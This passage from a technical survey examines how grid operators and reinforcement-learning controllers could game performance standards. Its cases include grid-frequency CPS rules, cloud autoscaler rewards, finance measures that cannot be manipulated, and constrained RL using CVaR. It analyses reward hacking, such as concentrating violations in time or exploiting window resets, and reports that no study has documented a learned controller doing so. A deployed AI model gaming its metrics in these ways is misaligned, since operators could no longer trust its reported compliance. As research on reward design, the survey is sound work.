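Here Δ*F* is the deviation from the scheduled frequency, and ε is a target for such deviations, 0.0228 Hz in the western grid. *B*, the region's frequency bias, is a negative number that reflects how much it must help when the frequency is off target. The score is

CPS1 = (2 − average of *f* over 12 months) × 100%

and must be at least 100%, so *f* may average at most 1. A region that produces too much while the frequency is already high has a positive *f*. If it produces too much while the frequency is low, it helps the grid and *f* is negative.

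Unlike a percentile, CPS1 accounts for the size of an imbalance, because doubling the imbalance at the same frequency doubles *f*. But a region can offset a very bad hour with good ones at any time in the same 12 months.

### Seventy-two hours a month

A second standard, CPS2, covered shorter periods. In at least 90% of the ten-minute periods in each calendar month, the region's average ACE had to stay within a fixed limit called L10. *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* (2015), also known as Order 810, describes CPS2 and records the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's approval of its replacement.

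A 30-day month has 4,320 such periods, so a region could exceed the limit in 432 of them, which is 72 hours a month or an average of 2.4 hours a day. A controller that optimised only CPS2 could give up on balance during the steep rise in demand every morning, just as the controller in the ten-level example gives up at level 10. The size of the imbalance in those periods did not affect CPS2. Opposite errors within a period also cancelled out, so 500 MW too much for five minutes and 500 MW too little for the next five averaged zero. Regions also had to meet CPS1, which limited how far they could exploit CPS2 in these ways.

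### The 30-minute limit

The replacement for CPS2 forbids a region to exceed a new ACE limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The limit changes with the frequency. When the frequency is too high, it is

limit = −10*B* × (3ε)²/Δ*F*

and applies only to regions that produce too much. When the frequency is too low, a matching limit applies to regions that produce too little. A region whose imbalance helps the grid therefore has no limit at all, whereas CPS2 limited its imbalance in either direction.

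Substituting this limit into the formula for *f* gives exactly 9. The new rule restricts how long a region's *f* may stay above 9, while CPS1 restricts its average.

It closes the 72-hour gap but leaves others. One minute within the limit restarts the count, so a region could exceed it for 30 minutes, return for one minute and repeat this all day. CPS1 limits how long this could continue. If *f* were about 9 during this cycle and zero for the rest of the year, the region would use up its whole CPS1 allowance in about 40 days. The count also restarts after any minute in which less than half of the frequency data is valid. NERC grades breaches by how long they last, not by how far ACE exceeded the limit, and the most severe grade starts at 75 minutes.

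When the frequency is close to its target, the limit becomes very loose. One large western region had an L10 of 118 MW. By NERC's formula, its new limit is about 1,140 MW when the frequency is off by 0.02 Hz and almost 23,000 MW when it is off by 0.001 Hz. (A table in the western field-trial report gives a tenth of these values, apparently because it omits the factor of 10.)

### Why the regulator changed the rule

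Order 810 does not mention gaming of CPS2 as a reason for the change. NERC's stated purpose was to keep the frequency within set limits, and it argued that the new rule improved reliability by taking the frequency into account. Operators can also calculate their position in real time and act on it. The 30 minutes come from an existing rule that gives operators that long to deal with an overload threatening the wider grid. NaturEner, a wind-power company, asked for 60 minutes so that operators could buy or sell power to correct an imbalance, but FERC refused.

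Some commenters feared that operators would game the new rule. Powerex, a company that trades electricity, argued that regions with commercial interests could deliberately balance their systems less carefully and rely on the grid instead. Their surplus power would flow over their neighbours' lines and displace customers who had paid to use those lines. New York's grid operator warned that a region could have a very large area control error (ACE) and still comply.

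FERC found no support in the record for Powerex's claim that this had happened during the field trial, and called the company's broader assertions largely speculative. It still ordered NERC to study the first two years under the new rule for large swings in ACE and unscheduled flows that could overload lines. It also invited Powerex to report any specific cases of deliberate misconduct.

### What happened when regions had more slack

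The trial in the western grid began in March 2010 and eventually included 27 regions with about 90% of the load. Participants no longer had to meet CPS2, but they still had to calculate it. The *NERC Reliability-Based Control Field Trial Draft Report* (2015) from WECC, the grid's reliability council, compares the results with those of 2009.

| Western grid | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency error over one minute | 0.010 Hz | 0.018 Hz |
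| over ten minutes | 0.008 Hz | 0.015 Hz |
| over an hour | 0.005 Hz | 0.011 Hz |

The largest increase came in the first year of the trial. Participants' scores on CPS1 and CPS2 also fell. Regions evidently used at least some of their new freedom, although a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes. The one-minute error stayed below the western target of 0.0228 Hz, so this looks more like using the error the standard permits than defeating the standard.

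The participants had foreseen the problem of the loose limit near 60 Hz, so they capped ACE at twice L10. They later raised the cap to four times L10, then in effect removed it for almost two years before restoring it. In its studies of overloaded lines, WECC found that the larger ACE values contributed to about 33% of cases and were a major cause in about 17%.

Breaches of the 30-minute limit fell from 23 in 2011 to 7 in 2013. Operators blamed storms, sudden changes in wind power, and generators that could not keep up with morning demand. Balance is hardest to keep in these conditions, but the operators' explanations do not suggest that they deliberately chose to fail then. The report does not count excursions that ended shortly before 30 minutes. A spike there, like the one in English hospitals just before four hours, would have shown that regions worked to the deadline.

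### A controller rewarded for gentler control

Power stations wear out faster if they change their output often, so a grid region that meets its standards by a wide margin may be wasting money. The 2011 paper *Stochastic optimal relaxed automatic generation control in non-Markov environment* trains an RL controller to use this margin, with a reward that favours both compliance and gentler control. In simulations, the controller sent fewer adjustments to power stations and reversed direction less often, while still meeting the standards. Operators can change how far it relaxes control while it is running.

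Zhou (2013), in *Multi-Objective Generation Control and Optimization for Large-Scale Power System Dispatch*, sets out the reward for a simpler version of this controller. Every three seconds, the controller observes the current value of CPS1 and whether ACE is positive or negative. It then chooses one of 15 adjustments between −500 and +500 MW. While CPS1 is between 100% and 200%, the reward is

*r* = −η(ACE − ACE\*)² − μ*k*²

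where ACE\* is a preset value and *k* is the number of steps between the chosen adjustment and zero on the 15-step scale. If CPS1 falls below 100%, its distance from a preset target replaces the ACE term. At 200% or more, the reward is zero, which is the maximum.

The ratio of η to μ determines how relaxed the controller is. With both set to 1, the largest adjustment carries the same penalty as an ACE 7 MW from the preset value. If μ is 50, the penalty equals that of a deviation of about 50 MW. In Zhou's simulation of two connected regions, a higher μ made the controller respond more slowly to a sudden change in load.

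This is a deliberate use of slack, as in the controllers for heating and cooling buildings. The reward also gives the controller hardly any reason to concentrate its violations. Zhou based it on current values because ten-minute averages would arrive too slowly for real-time control, so the controller gets no information about how many of its 432 periods it has used. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward ten minutes away has less than a billionth of the weight of an immediate one. The ACE term is squared, so the reward penalises one large imbalance more than several small ones with the same total.

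### Does a CPS1 reward concentrate violations?

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) make the most direct claim that a learning controller hides violations, in *Intelligent Frequency Control Strategy Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a controller that considers only CPS standards can easily concentrate its frequency violations in short periods, especially in a grid with a lot of wind power. The long-term score stays high because it is not very sensitive to short-term changes.

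They make this claim in the introduction and cite three sources for it. One is a study of how wind power affects control performance standards. Judging by their titles, the other two are about software for calculating a grid's frequency response and an expert system for scheduling power stations.

Their remedy is to give the controller two rewards:

*R*₁ = −λ₁(ACE − limit)²

*R*₂ = −λ₂(200% − CPS1)²

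The limit in *R*₁ is the new ACE limit, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ vary with conditions. Neither reward includes the 30 minutes, and the controller observes only the current ACE, so it has no measure of how long ACE has been over the limit. As printed, *R*₁ is highest when ACE is exactly at the limit, so a region with no imbalance scores worse than one at the limit. The paper does not discuss this.

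The simulation has two identical regions. During training, the load in one rises and falls by 100 MW every 20 minutes for about five and a half hours. Zhang and colleagues then tested four controllers with random disturbances of the same size.

| Controller | Frequency deviation | CPS1 | Score on the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded on CPS1 only | 0.0143 Hz | 196% | 86.4% |
| Both standards, results combined after learning | 0.0132 Hz | 197% | 96.2% |
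| Both standards in the reward, conventional choice of actions | 0.0129 Hz | 199% | 97.2% |
| Both standards in the reward, new method for choosing actions | 0.0064 Hz | 200% | 98.5% |

The paper does not define the score in the last column, but it is presumably the share of time within the limit. The controller rewarded only on CPS1 comes close to the ideal 200% on that standard but does much worse on the new limit, so a controller can score almost perfectly on CPS1 and still have poor short-term control.

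The paper doesn't give the distribution of the violations' length or size, so it is unclear whether they were concentrated. It describes one curve in which the CPS1-only controller stays outside the frequency limit for longer than permitted and then drops steeply, while the new controller stays within the limit. But the new controller also more than halved the average frequency deviation, so it may simply be better at control. The two controllers differ in both their reward and how they choose actions, and either difference could explain the result.

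The third controller offers a fairer comparison because it chooses actions in the conventional way. Its average deviation is only 10% lower than the CPS1-only controller's, but its score on the new limit is almost 11 points higher. This would fit the idea that a CPS1 reward lets a similar total error bunch up. The evidence is weak because the limit depends on ACE as well as frequency, and the paper does not show how much results vary between runs.

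The simulation shows that a controller does worse on a standard missing from its reward, but it largely assumes that violations are concentrated in time. Even if they were, that wouldn't show that the controller had learned to exploit a yearly window. Its training covered less than six hours, and its discount factor was again 0.9 per step.

### How autoscalers learn about violations

The penalties in Autothrottle and *SAIR* grow with latency above the limit. Two other designs show how much the exact formula matters.

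*AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues) adopts the reward of an earlier autoscaler, FIRM. This reward is the sum of a resource utilisation score and a service score. The service score is the latency limit divided by the measured latency, capped at 1. If the limit is 100 ms, a latency of 200 ms scores 0.5, one second scores 0.1 and ten seconds scores 0.01. Raising latency from 100 ms to 200 ms therefore lowers the service score by 0.5, while raising it from one second to ten lowers it by only 0.09.

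This formula can reward a controller for concentrating delay in fewer intervals. Two intervals at 200 ms score 1.00 in total, while one at 100 ms and one at ten seconds score 1.01. A controller that could choose between these outcomes would score higher with the second, even before counting any servers it might save. The penalty grows with latency, but more and more slowly, so very bad intervals are penalised only slightly more than bad ones. This follows from the formula, but Qiu and colleagues do not report such behaviour.

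Their data on early training show a different kind of failure. In the first 100 training episodes, the RL controller caused about 56 times as many SLO violations as a rule-based one, and its processor utilisation was about 32% lower. It did worse on both measures because it was still trying out actions that did not work, not because it had learned to sacrifice one measure for the other.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, use a step penalty. (They are a separate team from the one that studied grid frequency.) Their benchmark, RLScale-Bench, simulates an autoscaler that runs between one and ten copies of an application and can add or remove up to two every 15 seconds. The reward is

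*r* = −(0.01 × copies + 1.0 × **1**[SLO violated])

before rescaling. The service violates its SLO if p95 reaches 500 ms or the error rate reaches 5%.

The most this controller can save in one step is 0.09, by running one copy instead of ten, and the penalty for a violation is 1.0. So unlike the controller in the ten-level example, it does not benefit from a violation it could avoid. During a sudden spike it may be unable to add copies fast enough, and then a p95 of 501 ms brings the same penalty as one of ten seconds. It could also let nearly 5% of requests fail in every step without recording a violation.

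### What the evaluations record

RLScale-Bench compares six RL algorithms with a carefully tuned version of the standard Kubernetes autoscaler on six traffic patterns, with five training runs per algorithm. Among the controllers that provided acceptable service, the autoscaler had the lowest cost for every pattern. On traffic with sudden bursts, the RL algorithm PPO averaged 13.7 violations, compared with 30 for the autoscaler, but its cost was 24% higher.

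The results give the cost, the number of violations and the average number of copies, but not how large the violations were or when they occurred. PPO's 13.7 violations could be scattered single steps with a p95 just over 500 ms, or an outage of more than three minutes. Some of the counts are also hard to interpret, because they reach 989 in a test that supposedly had only 240 steps.

An algorithm called DDPG kept costs low at the expense of users, but this was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking. It always ended up running a single copy, which gave it the lowest cost in the benchmark and hundreds of violations on most traffic patterns. The penalty for those violations far outweighed the savings from running fewer copies, so DDPG did badly by its own reward. The experimenters blame its continuous outputs, which were a poor match for a task with only five possible actions, and add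 that longer training might have helped.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, retested three influential RL systems for managing computing resources and found something closer to a hidden side effect than to hidden violations. One of the systems, an autoscaler published in 2019, minimises a weighted sum in which breaches of the service agreement have a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09 and configuration changes 0.01. The trained controller made about 1,500 configuration changes in each test window, compared with 56 for a simple threshold rule. These changes barely affected the weighted sum because their weight was so small.

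When the researchers raised that weight to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead under normal conditions became about five times as large, but the winner of every test stayed the same. This case doesn't involve percentiles or windows, because every change counted towards the total. It shows that a trained controller can do something very often when its reward barely penalises it, and that readers who see only the total will miss this.

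Khilji and colleagues also found that a favourable average may reflect a weak baseline. When measurements reached the controllers ten seconds late, the same RL autoscaler beat the threshold rule, which kept swinging between too few and too many servers, by 965 cost units. Its advantage over a rule modelled on the Kubernetes autoscaler was only 23 units, and that rule had the lower cost when measurements were up to date. They recommend that evaluations report violations, configuration changes, overload peaks and tail latency separately. They list the use of SLOs as rewards as a possible cause of failure, but did not test it.

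### No documented case so far

No published study seems to document a trained controller that learned to exploit a window's reset or the share of cases that a percentile metric leaves out. The closest example is the CPS1-only grid controller, but its simulation does not show how violations were distributed. The strategies in earlier sections come from mathematical proofs, people, or programs whose designers chose the strategy.

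The design of these controllers explains part of this. Most receive a reward at every step rather than a single one at the end of a month. Many also can't observe the information they would need to hide violations. RLScale-Bench gives its controllers processor use, memory, the request rate, p95, the error rate and the number of copies, but not the time left in a window or the allowance already used. An autoscaler that sets only the number of copies also can't choose which requests to delay, so it could move failures between periods but not from one user to another.

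Researchers have also had few chances to observe such behaviour outside the laboratory because, according to Khilji and colleagues, RL is still not used at scale to manage services in production. In the laboratory, they have mostly recorded averages and counts. If a controller had made the slowest 5% of requests much slower, or joined ten short violations into one long one, RLScale-Bench would have reported the same p95 and the same number of violations.

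The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that learning controllers don't behave this way. This evidence is weakest for a controller that observes its remaining error budget and receives a reward or penalty at the end of each month, because none of these studies trained one.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could train the same algorithm twice in the same simulator, once with a lump-sum penalty at the end of each window and once with a charge for every violation. Both controllers would observe the time and allowance left in the window. The researchers would record when each violation started, how long it lasted and how large it was. The inventory problem that Hosseinifard and colleagues studied would be a good starting point because its best policy is already known.

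## How far does a continuous cost help?

A fixed charge for every violation removes the reward for timing, but it is the same for a request that takes a minute as for one that takes 201 ms. A *continuous cost* grows with the size or duration of a violation, so making a bad interval worse always adds to the total. In the ten-level example, it lowers peak latency from 2,000 to 316 ms and uses less capacity, but far more intervals slightly exceed the limit.

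### Linear, quadratic and other convex costs

Let *e* be the excess latency, which is zero up to the limit:

*e* = max(0, latency − limit)

The *linear excess cost* is *w* × *e*, where the weight *w* is the cost per millisecond. The *quadratic cost* is *q* × *e*². Both are convex, so each further millisecond adds at least as much cost as the one before.

Under a step penalty, extra capacity helps only if it is enough to reach the limit, whereas under a continuous cost the controller adds capacity as long as one more unit lowers the excess cost by more than the unit's price. A linear cost rises by the same amount for every millisecond beyond the limit. A quadratic cost rises ten times as fast at 100 ms over the limit as at 10 ms over, so the first few milliseconds add almost nothing.

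### The ten load levels again

Suppose the controller pays one per unit of capacity, as before, and 0.02 per millisecond of excess latency. At load level *s*, latency is 200*s*/*a* ms, so the total for any capacity *a* below *s* is

*a* + 0.02 × (200*s*/*a* − 200) = *a* + 4*s*/*a* − 4.

This is lowest at *a* = 2√*s*. At levels 1 to 4, that amount is at least the *s* units needed to meet the limit, so the controller meets it exactly. At levels 5 to 10, the controller provides 2√*s* units and latency is 100√*s* ms, rising from 224 ms at level 5 to 316 ms at level 10.

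| Rule | Average capacity | Latency at level 10 | Mean latency | Intervals over 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile limit, 10% allowed | 4.6 | 2,000 ms | 380 ms | 10% |
| Linear, 0.02 per ms | 4.26 | 316 ms | 243 ms | 60% |
| Quadratic, 0.0002 per ms² | 4.37 | 269 ms | 242 ms | 90% |
| Linear, 0.045 per ms | 5.45 | 211 ms | 201 ms | 10% |
| Linear, 0.02 per ms, plus 1.2 per violation | 5.13 | 316 ms | 212 ms | 10% |

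With a weight of about 0.024, the linear cost keeps latency down at the peak while the controller uses the same 4.6 units as under the percentile limit. Latency at level 10 is 287 ms.

In the last column, levels 5 to 9, which met the limit before, now exceed it by 24 to 100 ms, and only level 10 is faster. If a customer's contract allows 10% of intervals to exceed 200 ms, 60% now do, and the provider pays the penalty even though mean latency has fallen from 380 to 243 ms. The quadratic cost makes this worse because its slope is zero at the limit, so the controller exceeds the limit a little at every level above the lowest, however large *q* is. An engineer can avoid this by starting the quadratic cost slightly below the limit. A linear cost does have a weight that ends all violations, 0.05 in this example.

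A linear cost alone meets the contract only if its weight is at least 0.045, which takes almost as much capacity as full compliance. Adding a charge of 1.2 per violation to the original cost takes less capacity. The fixed charge makes it worthwhile to comply up to level 9, and the linear part keeps level 10 at 316 ms. The provider then uses about half a unit more capacity than under the percentile limit alone, and the peak is six times faster.

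A continuous cost is also easier to learn from. Under a step penalty, trying 9.9 units instead of 10 at level 10 sharply raised the total. Under the linear cost, the same change lowers the total from 10 to 9.94, and further small steps lead to the best capacity.

### Costs that flatten out

A penalty can be continuous and still favour very bad intervals. *MSARS*, a controller for applications made of many small services, is one case. *MSARS* (2024) gives a service score of 1 up to the response-time limit, and beyond it

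exp(−((time − limit)/limit)²).

The score is 0.37 at twice the limit and 0.02 at three times the limit, so it can barely fall further beyond that. Two intervals at twice the limit score 0.74 in total, while one at the limit and one at ten times the limit score 1.00. The reward in AWARE has the same weakness in a milder form.

Even a linear penalty may not be enough. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg (2000), in *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion*, study an investor who maximises average final wealth minus a penalty of *A* × (shortfall)^γ for ending below a benchmark. The penalty is the same for any shortfall when γ = 0, linear when γ = 1 and quadratic when γ = 2. They prove that for any γ from 0 to 1, the best plan reaches the benchmark in intermediate states and leaves the investor with nothing in the worst ones. With γ above 1, the investor accepts small shortfalls that grow as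 wealth becomes more expensive in the intermediate states, and loses everything only in extreme cases.

The linear penalty fails here because a unit of wealth in a given state has a fixed price, and the penalty gives it a fixed value. If the price is higher than the value, an investor gains by giving up every unit. Basak and Shapiro's investor kept partial insurance under a limit on expected loss because the investor's utility function already discouraged very low wealth.

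In the ten-level example, diminishing returns have the same effect. At level 10, the second unit of capacity cuts latency by 1,000 ms, while the tenth cuts it by only 22 ms. If the service instead rejects whatever it can't handle, each unit of capacity serves one unit of load, so returns don't diminish and the curvature has to come from the cost itself. Capacity costs 1 per unit, or 3 per unit at level 10, when servers are scarce. With a charge of 2 per unit of rejected load, the controller serves everything up to level 9, then drops to the minimum capacity at level 10 and rejects nine tenths of the load. With a charge of half the square of the rejected load, the controller rejects one unit at each of levels 2 to 9 and three at level 10.

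### Who should wait?

The curvature of the cost function also determines which users bear a delay. Koole recommends the average excess for call centres partly because it makes serving the longest-waiting caller first optimal, but other orders can be equally good under this metric. Suppose two callers are 10 and 280 seconds past the limit, one agent is free now and another will be free in a minute. The total excess is 350 seconds whoever goes first. The sum of the squared excesses is 83,300 if the longest-waiting caller goes first and 115,700 otherwise.

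Soh and Gurvich analyse this ambiguity for targets on average delay in *What's in a Constraint?*. In their model, a manager wants the fewest agents who can keep the average wait below a target. If all callers belong to one class, any order of service meets the target equally well, as long as no agent is idle while someone waits. First-in-first-out and last-in-first-out therefore meet the target equally well, although the first suits callers for whom each extra minute is worse than the last (a convex cost) and the second suits callers for whom each extra minute matters less than the last. In the earlier example of a call centre with 60 stranded callers, both ways of clearing the backlog gave an average wait of three minutes.

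For a single class, the remedy is to require first-in-first-out service, or to choose the policy with the smallest variance of delay. For a given average delay, that policy also has the smallest average squared delay, so a quadratic cost leads to the same choice.

With several classes of customer, serving each class first-in-first-out is not enough, because the manager can still shift waiting from one class to another. Soh and Gurvich therefore minimise an index of dispersion (variance divided by mean), weighted by how often each class calls. Alternatively, the manager can keep each class's share of the queue fixed. In *Scheduling Flexible Servers with Convex Delay Costs in Many-Server Service Systems*, an agent who becomes free takes the next caller from the class whose queue most exceeds its set share of the total. If contract customers should make up 30% of the queue and 8 of 20 waiting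 callers have contracts, the agent takes a contract customer next. Under this rule, the call centre in Milner and Olsen's model could not fill its peak queue with contract customers alone.

### Acting before the limit

A scheduler that compares only current costs handles a linear excess cost badly. Another second of waiting costs nothing until the limit and a constant amount afterwards, so the scheduler treats a request as having no urgency until it is late. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to criticise the rule in its title, a standard scheduling rule that ranks each job by its current cost per second times the rate at which the server completes such jobs. Van Mieghem (1995), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, proved that the rule is close to optimal for convex costs in very heavy traffic. Under normal traffic,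 it prioritises jobs with a deadline over jobs with a steady cost only after the deadline has passed. In simulations by Li and colleagues, prioritising them earlier substantially reduced the total cost.

Their alternative ranks a job by the cost it would have after a further random wait *X*, averaged over all possible values:

rank = μ × E[*c*(*t* + *X*)]

Here *t* is the time the job has already waited, *c* its cost per second, μ the completion rate, and *X* an exponentially distributed time with rate μ − λ, where λ is the arrival rate of that class. Suppose a server completes 100 requests a second, the limit is 200 ms, and a late request costs five times as much per second as a background job. If 50 requests with a limit arrive each second, they should overtake background jobs after 168 ms. If 90 arrive, they should overtake after 39 ms, because a queue is more likely to delay them. *LookAhead*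 (Gurushankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that for two classes, one with a constant cost, no other ranking does better if older jobs of a class always go first.

A learning controller that optimises only for immediate results, such as a contextual bandit, could make the same mistake with a queue. A continuous cost gives it an incentive to finish late work, but the controller may not learn to prevent work from becoming late.

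### Performance measures that cannot be manipulated

Finance has a more general theory of which measures people can game. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) showed that fund managers can game popular performance measures, and worked out when a measure exists that managers cannot game.

*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes two of the tricks. The Sharpe ratio, a popular measure, divides a fund's average return above the risk-free rate by the variability of its returns. A manager who has had a lucky start can improve the ratio by holding only safe assets for the rest of the period. A manager can also sell options that insure the buyer against a rare crash, and collect a steady income until the crash comes. The first trick depends on the record so far,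 as gaming a measurement window does, and the second moves losses into a few rare cases, as gaming a percentile limit does.

The theory starts from four requirements. The measure must give a single score, must not depend on the size of the fund, and must fit the standard theory of market prices. And a manager without special information must not be able to expect a higher score by departing from the market benchmark. A measure that meets these requirements has four properties:

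- It rises with every return.
- It is concave, so a large loss lowers it by more than several small ones with the same total. For costs, the equivalent is convexity.
- It adds up separate terms for each period, so earlier results do not change the effect of later ones.
- Each term is a power of the return.

The resulting score is

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δ*t*) × ln[(1/*T*) Σ *x*(*t*)^(1 − ρ)],

where *x*(*t*) is one plus the fund's return in period *t*, divided by one plus the risk-free rate, *T* is the number of periods, Δ*t* is the length of each in years, and ρ sets the aversion to risk. Suppose a fund sells crash insurance, gains 1% in 119 months and loses 50% in one, while the risk-free rate is zero. Its average return is almost 0.6% a month. With ρ = 3, however, the score is −3.3% a year, so the fund ranks below cash. Before the crash, its record looks excellent on this measure too.

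The measure also depends on honest reporting. Under its formula, smoothing reported returns can raise the score, although Rácz writes that it cannot. With ρ = 3, returns of +10% and −10% score −1.5% per period. If the manager reports the same total loss as −0.5% in each period, the score rises to −0.5%. An operator who averages latency over five minutes before applying a quadratic cost hides spikes in the same way.

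The first three properties have clear equivalents for a service. The cost should rise with every delay, be convex, and add up over time regardless of the record so far, as in the linear incentives that remove the reward for timing. This is an analogy, because the proof relies on market prices.

A contract can be gamed even when the measure it uses cannot be manipulated. Foster and Young prove in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) that managers without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward skill, even one with postponed bonuses, repayments or penalties. Some performance measures, they note, cannot be manipulated. A provider's losses under an SLA, like a manager's, are usually capped, but a controller's reward has no such cap unless an engineer adds one.

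### Setting the weight

A percentile target requires only a limit and a share, which customers can understand. A continuous cost requires a weight on delay, and small changes in that weight matter. In the ten-level example, 60% of intervals exceed the limit at a weight of 0.02, 10% at 0.045 and none at 0.05. The right weight also depends on the price of capacity. If that price doubles and the weight stays at 0.02, 80% of intervals exceed the limit and peak latency rises from 316 to 447 ms.

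An operator can find the weight by working backwards from a decision they already consider right. If 8 units are appropriate at level 10, the implied weight is 8²/(200 × 10) = 0.032. Finance uses the same approach, choosing ρ so that the market benchmark scores well.

Step penalties do not avoid the problem. *Reclaimer* (2023) describes a controller for cloud applications that receives a reward of −1 whenever p99 over one second exceeds the limit, and otherwise α times the share of processor cores it leaves unused. The designers tried α values of 0.1, 1 and 10, and note that larger values make the controller more tolerant of occasional violations. Suppose the controller uses half the cores without violations and could cut this to 40% at some risk of a violation. The cut raises the expected reward if that risk is below about 1% with α = 0.1, or below about 14% with α = 10, a tolerance few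 operators would recognise from the value of α alone.

Extra terms in the reward can also shift the best policy. *Learning to Remember* gives SLO compliance a weight of 0.55 but leaves out a term for following the demand forecast. That term would have penalised the spare capacity a service needs while demand is rising.

### Large penalties and unstable training

An unbounded cost lets a few extreme cases dominate the total. With a 200 ms limit and a linear cost, a request that hangs for an hour counts as much as about 36,000 requests that are each 100 ms late. With a quadratic cost, it counts as much as about 1.3 billion. If faulty hardware caused the hang, the controller learns nothing useful from it.

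Rescaling the reward doesn't solve this. In RLScale-Bench, Zhang and colleagues rescale all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which stabilises training. The rescaling works with their step penalty because the worst reward is never far from the typical one. If they replaced that penalty with a linear cost of 1 per 500 ms of excess, p95 might once exceed the limit by 50 seconds. The value of saving one copy of the application would then shrink about ninetyfold after rescaling, and could become hard to distinguish from noise.

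Engineers therefore often cap the penalty. *RAPID* (2023) divides a cloud server between a high-priority program and background jobs. During a violation, the penalty is the program's measured or predicted result relative to its target, capped at 2.5 to reduce noise in training. Its designers reason that all severe violations call for the same response, throttling the background jobs as much as possible. The controller also receives no reward for background work during a violation, so it has no incentive to make a severe one worse.

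A controller that still saves money during a violation does have that incentive. In the ten-level example with a weight of 0.02, suppose the penalty stops growing at 500 ms, 2.5 times the limit. The penalty for a violation is then at most 6. At level 10, the best moderate capacity has a total of 8.65, while minimum capacity has a total of 7. The controller chooses minimum capacity at levels 8 to 10, with latencies of 1,600 to 2,000 ms, which is worse than under the percentile limit. With a cap at 600 ms, it never does this. A cap is safe here only if the maximum penalty exceeds what the controller could save by abandoning an interval.

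Other designs limit the damage from outliers without removing the incentive to reduce them. *Tera-SpaceCom* (2024), on computing in satellite networks, uses a mild penalty for latency up to a threshold and a steeper one for the part above it. The total penalty keeps rising with latency, but more slowly than a squared penalty would. *Prompt-Tuned LLM-Augmented DRL for Dynamic O-RAN Network Slicing* (2025), which divides a mobile network's capacity among services, adds an exponential penalty when a service falls far short of its target. For a throughput target, this penalty has a maximum because throughput can't fall below zero.

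### When the harm really does jump

Some delays do all their harm at a deadline. If an error correction for a quantum computer arrives too late to use, further delay does no more damage, but a linear cost would make the controller use capacity on worthless work. A step penalty is accurate in this case, and the controller is right to drop the late task.

Many missed deadlines cause both kinds of harm, as when a traveller misses a connection and then waits for hours. A fixed charge plus a continuous cost can represent this. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) charges the hospital's controller 10 per minute for each patient still waiting after 5 pm, and another 50 per minute for each patient still in the hospital after 7 pm. A patient who waits until 7:30 pm adds 3,000 to the total. If each charge applied only once, that patient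 would add 60, and the controller would have no reason to hurry after 7 pm.

### What the cost still omits

Even a convex cost penalises only the quantities it includes. *SAIR* applies its quadratic penalty to p99, so the penalty does not depend on how far the slowest 1% of requests exceed that value. To limit their delays, the cost must penalise each request's excess delay individually.

When the penalty is applied also matters. *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* (2025) criticises, as prone to reward hacking, three rewards that researchers have used to shorten the handling of cases such as insurance claims. The three are one point per completed case, a penalty equal to the time each completed case took, and a reward of 1/(1 + time) per completed case. The second is linear in time but applies only on completion, so a case that takes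 three days incurs a penalty of 3, while a case that nobody ever finishes incurs none.

The solution is to penalise the controller for each case for as long as it is open. *Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at scale* (2025) proves that the rewards in its scheme add up to minus the total time all cases take, so the controller has an incentive to keep the number of open cases low. If a service's users can give up, abandoned requests need a separate penalty, as they do under smooth goodput.

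### No direct comparison yet

No published experiment seems to have trained the same controller once with a step penalty and once with a continuous cost for SLO violations. *Reclaimer*, *RAPID* and *MSARS* use different rewards, but they also control different systems, so comparing their results cannot isolate the reward's effect. RLScale-Bench would suit such a test because it already holds the network size, training time and traffic constant across algorithms, but Zhang and colleagues have so far used only the step penalty. The lower peak in the ten-level example is therefore a calculation for an ideal controller, and it is not yet known how much of that gain would remain given the noise of training.

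## How far does a constraint on the whole tail help?

A continuous cost needs a weight, and the right weight changes whenever the price of capacity does. With a constraint, the operator instead sets a limit, such as "the slowest 10% of intervals average at most 400 ms", and the training program computes the weight. In the ten-level example, adding this limit to the percentile target cuts peak latency from 2,000 to 400 ms but uses 9% more capacity. Learning controllers have had mixed results with such limits, and on some tasks every tail constraint researchers tried has failed.

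### Keeping reward and cost apart

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the controller receives a reward and, separately, a cost that measures harm, such as the number of seconds spent over a limit. It practises on many *episodes*, which are complete runs of the task, and looks for the behaviour with the highest reward that keeps the cost within a limit *d*. Most algorithms turn the limit into a price λ, as in the derivation of the cheapest percentile policy, but they learn the price during training. The controller maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each batch of episodes the program updates λ:

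λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − *d*))

Here η sets how quickly the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the controller is above the limit and falls while it is below. If no behaviour can meet the limit, the weight keeps rising until the reward hardly matters.

The result depends on which summary of the episodes serves as the measured cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25, in which 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each.

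- **Mean:** the average cost is 10, so the controller meets the limit.
- **Percentile:** the 90th percentile is 0, so the controller meets this limit too. It would still do so if the ten bad episodes cost 10,000 each, whereas the mean would then be far too high.
- **CVaR:** the worst 10% of episodes cost 100 on average, four times the limit.
- **Every episode:** ten episodes break the limit. Few services could promise to meet this version, because hardware fails.

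A controller that keeps the CVaR of the worst 10% of outcomes below some value also keeps the 90th percentile below it, because the average of those outcomes can't be lower than the mildest of them. Keeping the 90th percentile below a value doesn't guarantee that the CVaR is below it too.

### The formula for CVaR

Averaging the worst outcomes seems to require finding the percentile first, which is awkward because the percentile moves whenever the controller changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided this with a formula that finds both at once:

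CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, *Z* − ν)]/α }

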